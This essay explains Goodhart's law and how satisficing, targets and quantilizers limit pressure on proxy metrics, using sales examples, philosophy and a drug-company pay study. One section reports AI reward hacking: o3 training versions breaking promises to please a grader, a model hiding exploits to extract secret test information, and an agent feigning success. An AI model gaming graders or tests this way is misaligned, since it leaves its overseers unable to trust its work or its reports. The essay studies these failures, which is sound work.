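# Satisficing and quantilization as ways to stop proxy metrics from being pushed to extremes

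## Why does pushing a proxy metric harder eventually make things worse?

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a measurable score that stands in for what somebody actually wants. Exam results stand in for learning, and a salesperson's orders stand in for what that person earns the firm. An option's true value is how good it is by the standard the proxy stands in for, and its overstatement is the amount by which its proxy score exceeds that value. If a salesperson books $100,000 of orders in March and customers cancel $30,000 of them in April, the overstatement in the March figure was $30,000.

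Even a rough proxy does little harm if nobody acts on it. The harm comes from optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a choice process favours options with high proxy scores. Someone who picks a sales plan by drawing lots applies no pressure, while a maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected proxy score, applies the most possible.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart told a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His paper, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*, was about Britain's troubles with a new system of monetary control after 1971.

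### A thousand ways to work a quarter

A hypothetical salesperson has 1,000 possible plans for the coming quarter and, acting out of habit, is equally likely to follow any of them. The proxy is the score on the sales dashboard. In 990 of the plans, the salesperson does ordinary work, spending varying amounts of time calling old customers and visiting new ones. These plans score from 0 to 98, with ten plans at each whole-number score, and each plan's true value equals its score. The other ten plans involve gaming the metric, such as by booking orders on false promises. Each scores 200 but has a true value of −1,000, because refunds and lost customers cost the firm far more than the orders bring in.

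The ordinary plans have an average true value of 49, so a random pick averages (990 × 49 − 10 × 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 38.5. A maximiser picks a plan with a proxy score of 200 and gets a true value of −1,000, even though a plan with a true value of 98 was available.

By the usual tests this is an excellent proxy, because it is exactly right for 99% of plans. A sales director who checked 20 plans at random would have about an 82% chance of finding no gaming plans, and so of seeing score and value agree perfectly. But such a check weights plans by how often people would ordinarily choose them, while a maximiser ignores those frequencies and picks the plan with the highest score. The ten gaming plans are all at the top of the ranking because their scores are overstated. If the same ten plans had scored 40, they would have hurt a random picker just as much but would not have affected a maximiser.

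Selecting for higher scores helps at first. Suppose the director rules out every plan that scores below 20. That removes 200 weak ordinary plans and no gaming plans, and a random pick from the remaining 800 averages 45.8, which is better than before. Raising the cutoff further removes only ordinary plans, so the share of gaming plans grows from 1% of the full list to 2% of the plans scoring 50 or more, 10% of those scoring 90 or more, and all of those scoring above 98. At some point, the growing share of disastrous gaming plans outweighs the better quality of the ordinary ones.

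### Four ways the link breaks

According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart called his 1975 line a throwaway remark. It did not explain why a reliable link would collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Pushing the metric less hard works well against some of these but poorly against others.

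Regressional failure is the mildest kind. The score is the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. A firm that promotes whoever sold most last quarter is selecting for luck as well as ability. If ability and luck vary equally across the team, and both follow bell curves, only half of any lead over the average is expected to come from ability. If someone sold 140 against a team average of 100, the best estimate of their ability is therefore 120. That is still higher than the best estimate for anyone else, so the firm would gain nothing by promoting a colleague who sold less. The sensible response is to discount the score and still pick the top scorer. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) propose a correction of this kind, but warn that it is often too hard to compute and requires a trustworthy picture of the noise.

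The reassurance also depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the same sum of goal and error and varies the distribution of the error. When the errors follow a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is weak. It becomes harmful when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that extremely large errors are much more common than equally large achievements. Score and goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores. In a sales office, for example, a clerk who types three extra zeros into one order can record higher quarterly sales than any salesperson could achieve.

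Some people would not call regressional failure an instance of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the original law was about something else and that a definition that includes plain noise is very broad. The historical point seems fair, since Goodhart was talking about attempts at control, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of regressional failure.

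Extremal failure happens when selection reaches options unlike any that people used to check the proxy. Among salespeople who make between 20 and 60 calls a day, more calls may well go with more revenue. If a manager demands 300 calls a day, the staff will make calls of a few seconds each, which sell nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure: either the true relationship was always curved but looked straight over the observed range, or the relationship itself changes past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The thousand sales plans have a boundary of the second kind, just above 98.

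Extremal failure is the strongest case for pushing less hard. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, typical options avoid this failure, and optimising too hard leads away from them. The proxy can break with little or no warning, so years of good results under mild pressure are weak evidence about what strong pressure would do.

Causal failure occurs only when someone intervenes on the proxy instead of just observing it. Suppose customers who ask for a product demonstration buy more because they were already keen. If the sales director then orders a demonstration for every customer, demonstrations go up but sales don't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when AI developers push a learned score too far, gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers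 by their score then yields longer answers that are no better.

Moderation only partly helps with this. Forcing demonstrations on half the customers wastes half as much time, but each demonstration is as useless as before. Where the link between proxy and goal was never causal, only a better understanding of the causes can fix the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where a moderate intervention beats an extreme one because the action itself weakens the link. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind.

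Adversarial failure involves other agents with aims of their own. For example, when a firm pays for each signed contract, a salesperson might get friends to sign contracts and cancel them after payday. The best-known example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Pushing the metric less hard should help somewhat, because lower stakes give people less reason to cheat, but it isn't reliable. A modest target is at least as easy to fake as a high one, and in one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models the agent needs to select only weakly on its own metric to hijack the regulator's choice. The salesperson's gaming plans count as adversarial failure as well as extremal failure if the salesperson picks them for the pay.

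Roughly speaking, Demski and Garrabrant expect the mechanisms to appear in a fixed order as pressure on the proxy rises: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. A firm that has learned to discount lucky quarters may have encountered only the regressional mechanism, which is the mildest.

### Pressure on AI systems

In AI the proxy is usually a reward, a number that an automatic grader or a scoring model attaches to each output, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a compact account of how this goes wrong. Write the reward of an answer as

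r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable the answer truly is, s is a spurious feature that the people who rated answers happened to favour, and α is the weight on the true part. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The number λ sets the pressure, and a smaller λ means more of it.

In the example of the thousand sales plans, with the dashboard score as the reward, a gaming plan is about 1.1 times as likely to be selected as a plan scoring 98 when λ = 1,000, and about 27,000 times as likely when λ = 10. Gans shows that the spurious part can dominate the selection as λ falls, and constructs a small example where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

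That result shows what can happen. The most careful recent evidence of what actually happens is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. The paper examines whether models come to aim at the grader's approval itself. This is hard to see from outside, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever grader and developers agree. As in the sales director example, grader and developers have agreed in every case anyone has checked.

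To separate what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants, researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership wants honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each copy then got a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the job by breaking that promise. Late in training, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

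The gap between copies is more reliable than either rate alone, because both sets of documents pushed the early version's promise-breaking well below where it started. That gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew over the run, while results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. The growth was clear on two of the four tests they examined most closely but doubtful on some comparisons in the other two, for reasons they could not establish. These were unfinished versions of one model, so the numbers do not describe the o3 that the public used. Still, more training against a grader went with more attention to the grader, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

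The problem also occurs outside laboratory versions. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing group. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including one of a game-playing agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. The accounts were chosen for being surprising, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is, but they do support the paper's more limited claim that it persists in the large models of recent years.

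A more accurate proxy would help with these problems, when one can be found. Two other remedies keep the same proxy but optimize it less strongly. The first is to stop at a set level, either by accepting a plan that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, or by paying for reaching a fixed target and nothing extra for exceeding it. The second is to choose less selectively. For example, a quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring actions among those people ordinarily take.

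## What did Herbert Simon mean by satisficing, and how does it limit the push?

Satisficing began as Herbert Simon's description of how people choose when they know little and can calculate little, not as a defence against bad measures. Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, objected to "economic man" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). This imaginary chooser knows the options, can work out what each one leads to and can rank all the results on a single scale. Simon saw no evidence that people make such computations in choices of any complexity.

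Chess shows how much computation it can take to find the best option. From a position in the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. When Simon looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had fewer than 100 lines of play to examine in each of two test positions.

In Simon's model, the chooser starts with an aspiration level, the minimum score at which an option is acceptable. The chooser judges options one at a time as they appear and stops at the first that reaches this level. Simon's 1955 paper describes this procedure without naming it. He introduced the word "satisfice" in a 1956 sequel, where he argued that such simple rules can work because real environments have structure that makes choosing easier.

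The aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a run of failures lowers it until an option passes. A chooser can also respond to failure by widening the search. In Simon's terms, a more persistent chooser relies more on this and less on lowering the level.

### Selling a house

Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price and takes the highest offer that exceeds it. If no offer does, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon raises the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any rational person would prefer $25,000. One answer is that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, and must accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer will come.

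An appendix works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the odds. This price equals what the seller would get on average by keeping the house today and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. The seller can therefore calculate it by working backward from the last day.

Suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must accept the third if they refuse the first two. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Half of second-day offers will meet that price, averaging $17,500, and otherwise the seller gets an average of $15,000 on the third day. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, which is the right acceptance price for the first day. Following this plan from the first day brings in $16,953 on average.

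Real sellers rarely know the odds of every future offer. Simon expects them to settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality", in which they start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust until they get an offer they accept. This can earn nearly as much as the best plan. In the three-day example, a seller who asks for $15,000 on both of the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less than the best plan. A seller who holds out for $19,000 on both days averages $15,855, about $1,100 less than the best plan.

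In this model, the score and the true value are the same. A $25,000 offer is better for the seller than a $16,000 one, and the seller settles for less because they don't know what offers will come. Setting a target because very high scores are suspect is a different idea that came later.

Simon knew that people use proxies to make decisions. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and kept disagreeing about how to divide money between upkeep and play supervision. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar for either achieved, so each administrator judged by a narrower aim. One wanted a green space in a crowded city, and the other wanted a place where children could play with adult guidance. Simon noted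 that self-interest can influence which aims people adopt. But the lecture presents measurable subgoals and satisficing as two ways of coping with hard decisions, and does not offer satisficing as protection against a bad subgoal.

### Three things people call satisficing

"Satisficing" now refers to a search that stops at a good enough option, a reward that is flat above a threshold, or a threshold that acts as a constraint while the chooser maximises something else. All three have roots in Simon's 1955 paper, but they affect optimisation pressure differently.

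Stopping a search early limits the pressure on a proxy because the chooser never sees most of the options, but it doesn't limit the pressure among the options already in view. Simon's house seller takes the highest of the day's acceptable offers, and Simon wrote elsewhere that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives "will choose the best of those known to be available." If all 1,000 sales plans from the earlier example were visible at once with their scores, a satisficer of this kind would pick a plan that games the score, just as a maximiser would.

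Simon's simplest pay-off is 1 for a satisfactory result and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, like a fixed bonus for reaching a sales quota. This removes the motive to exceed the target but doesn't prevent the chooser from doing so. If the target is 50, the chooser is indifferent between scores of 60 and 200, and picks by habit, convenience or whim. Some upward pressure remains when the chooser can't be sure of a plan's score in advance, because a plan that should score about 200 is more likely to reach 50 than one that should score about 60.

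Simon treats a minimum pay-off as a constraint in his discussion of linear programming, a method for planning under fixed limits on things like labour and steel. He suggests adding the minimum to the list of limits, finding any plan that satisfies them all, and stopping there. A planner who then maximises something else under those limits shifts the pressure to that other quantity. A salesperson might, for example, choose the plan that takes the fewest hours among those scoring at least 50. If booking orders on false promises takes an afternoon and honest selling takes weeks, this rule always selects a gaming plan. If a sales director instead chose the plan likely to bring the fewest complaints among those scoring at least 50, the director would probably reject the gaming plans first.

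### Where to set the target

How well satisficing limits the push depends heavily on how high the target is. Suppose the salesperson draws at random from the thousand plans, ten of which are disastrous gaming plans with the top score, and adopts the first one that reaches the target.

| Target | Chance of a gaming plan | Average true value | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 38.5 | 1 |
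| 50 | 2% | 52.5 | 2 |
| 70 | 3.3% | 47.9 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 5% | 34.6 | 5 |
| 90 | 10% | −15.4 | 10 |
| 99 | 100% | −1,000 | 100 |

A target of 50 beats a random pick by 14 points, because it removes the weaker half of the ordinary plans and only doubles the chance of gaming. The best target is 53, which gives an average true value of 52.6. Any target above 78 does more harm than good. A target of 90 is much worse than no target, and a target of 99 is as bad as outright maximising.

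The table assumes that someone fixes the target in advance, but Simon's aspiration levels move. If a salesperson keeps finding acceptable plans after two draws, then on Simon's account the level should rise. If it rises from 50 to 90, the average outcome falls from 52.5 to −15.4. Discovering a gaming plan would make matters worse, because scores of 200 would then be easy to get. Adjusting the level helps a house seller learn the market, but it also gradually removes the protection that a modest target gives against a flawed proxy.

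How "good enough" is defined also matters. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* distinguishes an absolute threshold from a comparative one, which requires a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement available. A comparative threshold is dangerous when the top scores are false. With these plans, even accepting half of the best available score sets the threshold at 100, and only gaming plans reach it.

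Absolute thresholds have a different weakness. If nothing the agent does can bring the situation up to the threshold, absolute satisficing requires the agent to improve it as much as possible, just as maximising would. A salesperson with a target they cannot reach is therefore under pressure to sell as much as possible unless the target is lowered. Simon's moving levels help only in this case.

### Is it rational to turn down something better?

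Simon's seller may get less than a perfectly informed seller would, but doesn't refuse a better offer that is already available. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and defended such refusals in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985). He describes someone who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack. This person would enjoy the snack, and isn't dieting or too busy to eat it, but is perfectly content without it. Slote also describes a fairy-tale hero who uses his one wish to ask for enough money to live comfortably, although he could have asked for a fortune. Few people would call either of them irrational, and Slote concludes that it can be rational to take less than the best for oneself.

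Slote also changes the house sale so that the seller can wait for a higher bid without any risk of losing the current offer. A buyer makes a firm offer in the range the seller considers good enough, and doesn't expect an answer for several days because the agent believed the seller was out of town. The seller is actually at home and accepts at once. Slote regards this as moderation, since the seller has no interest in doing better.

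In a footnote, Slote concedes that a seller with firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000 can take the $90,000. Holding out for more would be a kind of "grubbing", but taking the higher of two firm offers would not, and the seller might need the extra money one day. This suggests that the moderate seller's appeal comes from not striving for more, which is close to Simon's idea of stopping the search, and has little to do with preferring the smaller sum.

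Philip Pettit, another philosopher, granted that the fairy-tale hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, but saw no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote replies that rational people often choose without a reason to prefer what they choose, as when two staircases lead equally well to the same party. That doesn't fit the hero's case, because the staircases are equally good and Slote accepts that the hero would be better off with the fortune. Slote's second, stronger reply is that for a moderate person, the fact that a fortune is far more than they need is itself a reason to decline it.

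A person can knowingly want something other than what is best for them, as Slote's reply to one objection rightly shows. The objection is that someone who settles for less is still maximising, with a dislike of excess among their preferences. Slote compares this to saying that someone who dies to save others must be pursuing their own good, because they preferred to die. But his comparison doesn't show that being good enough is by itself a reason to take less. The hero must also think that a fortune would be too much.

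*We Are Optimizers* describes a case with no such further considerations. A man called Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before, so the fifth is about 2.07 times the first. He knows all the offers in advance, no time passes between them, all the buyers are committed, and he cares only about the price. It is hard to think of a reason for him to take the first offer. Similarly, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, finds it hard to see the point of choosing a worse option when the options are already clearly ranked, even if the worse one is satisfactory.

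Under satisficing consequentialism, a moral theory, an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Ben Bradley argued in 2006 that such theories permit people to prevent good for no reason. If rescuers are about to save ten people and saving six would count as good enough, a simple threshold would allow a bystander to obstruct the rescue of the other four. Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected the theory for more than twenty years, largely because it permits this kind of gratuitous harm.

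Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to save the theory by limiting how much willpower morality can demand, while requiring people to do at least as much good as they can with the effort they make. *When Enough Is Not Enough* instead proposes requiring a sufficiently high ratio of benefit to burden. Either repair may suit a theory of moral duty, where the worry is that morality is too demanding. But both would be poor ways to limit pressure on a proxy, because a salesperson can score 200 with very little effort by booking orders on false promises.

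Bradley's objection and the Moe example both assume that the better option is actually better. A salesperson who declines a plan that scores 200 but is worth −1,000 gives up nothing of value. So the case for using a target against Goodhart's law depends on the high scores being unreliable, not on Slote being right, and his snack and wish examples provide no evidence about whether they are unreliable.

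### Do search costs or faulty scores make satisficing optimal?

Many philosophers make the more modest claim that satisficing makes sense when finding the best option is impossible or impractical. The philosopher Tucker describes a consensus that people who don't know all their options may take the best one they know of, provided it is good enough. This raises the question of whether satisficing is a form of optimising.

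Schmidtz thinks satisficing and optimising differ even when they lead to the same choice. An optimiser who accounts for search costs stops when those costs exceed the expected gain from looking further. A satisficer stops on finding something good enough, and doesn't need to estimate what else is available. Schmidtz describes an acquaintance who listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it and stayed there.

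Schmidtz justifies satisficing as part of a larger optimisation. Time spent finding the ideal house or toothpaste is taken from the rest of one's life, so someone who wants life as a whole to go well will often settle for good enough in its parts. In the Nobel lecture, Simon likewise allowed that choice with adjustable aspiration levels might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. It mattered more to Simon that people could actually choose this way.

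This is a convincing account of house-hunting, but it doesn't help with a flawed proxy. The effort of searching gives a reason to stop somewhere, but nothing makes that point safe. Suppose each draw from the thousand plans takes effort worth one dashboard point, and the salesperson takes scores at face value. A salesperson holding a plan that scores 98 has a 1% chance of drawing one that scores 200, a gain of 102 points. The next draw is therefore worth 1.02 points on average, slightly more than the effort it takes, so the salesperson keeps drawing until a gaming plan turns up.

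If each draw subtracts two points, the same calculation gives a target of 86 or above, and plans chosen that way have an average true value of 14, well below the 38.5 of a random pick. The target falls to 50 only when the deduction is more than 13 points per draw. A smaller deduction makes the result worse because the salesperson keeps looking for higher scores, which are the false ones.

Errors in the measure are a better reason to stop short of the maximum. A target is useful to someone who suspects that some high-scoring options are disastrous but can't tell which. Someone who knew exactly which scores were overstated could correct them and wouldn't need a target. Like Simon's house seller, the person who needs a target is acting on limited knowledge, but in this case they don't know how far to trust the score.

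That ignorance also makes it hard to choose the target, because the best target depends on the true value of the gaming plans, and the dashboard scores are the same whatever that value is. A target of 53 is best here only because each gaming plan has a true value of −1,000. If that value were −100, the best target would be 80. If it were −10,000, any target that ruled out even the weakest ordinary plans would do worse than a random pick.

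## How does a fixed sales target change what salespeople do?

Many firms pay their salespeople all-or-nothing bonuses, much like Simon's simplest pay-off. Under a bonus plan, a salesperson gets a lump sum for reaching a quota, a set level of sales for the period, and nothing more for sales beyond it. Under a commission plan, the salesperson gets a fixed amount for every unit sold beyond the quota. Schöttner's *Optimal Sales Force Compensation in Dynamic Settings* cites a 1998 survey of 266 companies in which 37% used only bonuses as incentive pay, 24% only commissions and 35% both.

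Unlike a commission plan, a bonus plan caps the reward for a proxy, so a firm that switches from one to the other gives some evidence of what the cap does.

### When some of the work can't be measured

In most jobs, the employer can measure only some of the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what this means for pay, and one of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay may well make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to shift teaching time from creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, to the basic skills that the tests cover.

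In the most extreme case, the best contract has no incentive pay at all. Suppose a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to work carefully, which isn't. The contractor is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. On a fixed wage, the contractor will divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers even a small reward for speed, the contractor will put all the hours into speed, because each hour of careful work would reduce the reward. If a careless job is worth nothing, the homeowner has then paid extra for a worthless job. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

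This all-or-nothing outcome depends on the two kinds of work being interchangeable to the contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for one measured and one unmeasured task. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of work becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly one kind becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The denominator lowers the rate when the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²).

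Suppose each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, and the unmeasured work is worth twice as much per hour. The numerator is then zero, so the best incentive rate is zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate goes up.

### What changes when the salesperson reaches the quota

A fixed wage removes the incentive to favor measured work over other work, but it also removes the reward for doing more measured work. A bonus plan keeps the incentive only until the salesperson reaches the quota.

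Suppose a salesperson can earn a $2,500 bonus by selling $100,000 in a quarter. A commission of 8.33% on sales above $70,000 would pay the same at $100,000 but more at any other level above $70,000.

| Sales in the quarter | Bonus plan pays | Commission plan pays |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $85,000 | $0 | $1,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $130,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

Suppose also that an hour spent with pharmacists brings in $400 of orders, while an hour spent with doctors brings in nothing this quarter. Above the commission quota, each hour with pharmacists earns the salesperson about $33. Under the bonus plan, the hour's value depends on how much it raises the chance of reaching the quota. If it raises the chance by two percentage points, it is worth $50, so just below the quota a bonus can give a stronger incentive to do measured work than a commission does.

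Once sales reach the $100,000 target, the salesperson earns nothing extra by selling more to pharmacists. Like the contractor on a fixed wage, they will spend the rest of the quarter with doctors if the employer prefers that. A salesperson on commission would still lose $33 for every hour spent away from the pharmacists.

### A drug company changes its pay plan

In *Bonuses Versus Commissions*, Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) tested these predictions at a large pharmaceutical firm in an emerging economy. They persuaded one of its divisions to replace its bonus plan with a commission plan in October 2008, and collected monthly data on 458 sales territories for 18 months before and 18 months after.

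The salespeople split their days between visiting pharmacies and visiting doctors. At pharmacies they booked orders, which counted towards their pay at once. They encouraged doctors to prescribe the firm's drugs, but these visits rarely led to immediate sales because pharmacists could legally substitute an equivalent brand. The firm believed that doctor visits mattered in the long run but had no good way to measure their results, so it required about 7.5 a day and penalised salespeople who made fewer.

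The old bonus was about 2.5% of the quota. For the new plan, managers chose a commission of 8.33% and lowered each quota by 30%, so that selling exactly the old quota would earn the same under either plan. Kishore and colleagues call such plans "equivalent", but the commission plan pays more at every other sales level above the new quota (see the table above). Average incentive pay per salesperson rose to about 2.4 times its old level, although the increase was only about 8% of the extra revenue.

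Kishore and colleagues estimate that the switch raised sales per salesperson by about 24%. The gains were largest where sales were lowest. They were about 42% at the tenth percentile, 22% at the median, 15% at the 75th percentile and 20% at the 90th.

They had expected the weaker sellers to gain most. In their model, sales equal effort times ability, and the burden of effort grows with the square of effort. Less able salespeople don't try for a bonus quota because reaching it would take too much effort. Some of them do try under the commission plan because it starts paying sooner. At the firm's actual rates, the model implies that the minimum ability at which the commission is worth pursuing is 92% of the minimum for the bonus.

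The direction of the sales result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. Every territory switched in the same month, so there was no control group. Kishore and colleagues chose this design partly because they worried that comparing two groups of staff side by side would change how both behaved. Before any adjustment, quarterly sales per salesperson rose by 10%, less than half the estimated 24%. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of controls, and the coefficient behind it rises from 0.239 to 0.558 when quota size is left out.

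Controls for each calendar month can't solve the problem, because a full set of them would absorb the effect of the switch along with everything else that changed in October 2008. The bonus period also included two summers and one winter, while the commission period included one summer and two winters, and demand in this market was seasonal and had been growing at double-digit rates. However, Kishore and colleagues report in a web appendix that controlling for industry sales left their results largely unchanged. Staff turnover was similar in the two periods, affecting 6.5% of territories under bonuses and 7.9% under commissions.

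### Where the time went

The evidence on visits is stronger because it includes changes within a single quarter. Among people who reached their quota, average daily visits changed as follows.

| | Bonus plan, before quota | Bonus plan, after quota | Commission plan, before quota | Commission plan, after quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits | 8.02 | 12.98 | 8.50 | 6.86 |
| Pharmacy visits | 6.30 | 3.37 | 6.27 | 8.45 |

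Before reaching the quota, salespeople on both the bonus and commission plans made only slightly more doctor visits than the firm required. A ceiling did not protect this unmeasured work before people reached it. After reaching the quota, those on bonuses made 62% more visits, while those on commission made 19% fewer. An economic trend can't easily explain opposite changes at the same point in the pay plan. With controls for territory, month, quota and group size, the contrast shrinks but stays large. People who had met their quota before the last month of the quarter made about a third more visits than usual under bonuses and about 15% fewer under commissions.

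The salespeople kept working after they earned the bonus, though they may have eased off. A doctor visit took 5 to 20 minutes and a pharmacy visit 25 to 45. At the midpoints of these ranges, time with customers fell from about 5.3 hours a day to 4.7 after people reached the bonus quota, and rose from about 5.4 to 6.4 hours after they reached the commission quota. These figures come from the salespeople's own reports, which managers checked at random. The number of doctor visits is itself a proxy, because it doesn't measure how useful each visit was.

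The extra pharmacy visits probably account for little of the rise in sales. Kishore and colleagues found that a doubling of pharmacy visits was associated with only about 4% more monthly sales, and they detected no effect from doctor visits. Average pharmacy visits rose by 37% after the switch, which on that estimate would add about 2% to sales. Errors in the visit reports could make the effect look smaller than it is. Unless these errors hid a much larger effect, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as more persuasive selling, market growth or easier terms for customers. Salespeople had some freedom over prices and credit, and generous credit can raise recorded sales by more than it raises their true value.

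### Sales moved from one quarter to the next

A salesperson who has earned this quarter's bonus can delay orders so that they count toward the next one. Someone who is just short can bring orders forward. Both are timing games, in which people move sales between pay periods without selling more.

To detect them, Kishore and colleagues grouped salespeople by how much of their quota they had sold after two months of the quarter. If sales drop in the third month and then jump in the first month of the next quarter, people have probably held orders back. A drop alone could just mean that they worked less. The table gives the coefficients for both months on a logarithmic scale, so −0.417 means sales about 34% below the level otherwise expected.

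| Share of quota sold after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: next month | Commission: last month | Commission: next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | −0.417 | +0.308 | +0.279 | +0.046* |
| Two-thirds to 100% | +0.147 | +0.026* | +0.096 | −0.001* |
| One-third to two-thirds | +0.051 | −0.121 | +0.053 | −0.005* |
| Less than one-third | −0.316 | +0.163 | −0.192* | +0.073* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

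Under the bonus plan, salespeople who had already met their quota sold 34% less in the last month of the quarter and 36% more in the month after. The two changes are about the same size, as one would expect if they were delaying orders rather than losing them. Salespeople who had reached less than a third of their quota showed a similar pattern, but their later gain was smaller than their earlier loss, so they may also have worked less. Those who had reached between one-third and two-thirds of their quota sold a little more at the end of the quarter and 11% less afterwards, which suggests that they brought orders forward.

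Salespeople on the commission plan showed little sign of this. Those who had met their quota sold 32% more in the last month, but there was no dip afterwards to suggest that they had moved those sales forward from the next quarter. Across both plans, only about 6% of quarters fell into this top group, so the most striking figures rest on relatively few cases. The figures also come from a trade with many small orders, which are easy to move between quarters. Sellers of large office equipment, for example, may have less opportunity to do this.

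### A target that most people missed

Over the whole period, average doctor visits fell from 10.08 a day under bonuses to 7.93 under commissions, while pharmacy visits rose from 4.92 to 6.74. The bonus had a ceiling and commissions did not, but that doesn't seem to explain the shift. Only 14% of salespeople met their quarterly quota under the bonus plan, compared with 60% under the commission plan. Those who missed their quota made 10.10 doctor visits a day under bonuses and 7.91 under commissions, almost the same gap as in the overall averages.

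So what happened after people reached their quota can explain only a small part of the average difference. Perhaps most of them thought they couldn't earn the bonus and had little reason to seek orders. The average territory sold only about 74% of the average quota under the bonus plan. For these people, the plan would have worked much like a fixed salary, which by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning leaves workers willing to do what the employer wants. The lower commission quota then gave many of them a reason to visit pharmacies instead.

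The visit data only weakly support this explanation. Salespeople who entered the last month of the quarter with less than a third of their quota made no more doctor visits than usual. But some may have given up on the bonus at the start of the quarter, and a comparison of last months would not show that.

The jump from 14% to 60% is also poor evidence that people were trying harder, although Kishore and colleagues cite it in support of their model. Average quotas were 18% lower under the commission plan, which would have raised the success rate even if sales had stayed the same. Nobody tried a bonus plan with the lower quota, so we can't tell from the data how much of the difference came from the ceiling and how much from setting the old target too high.

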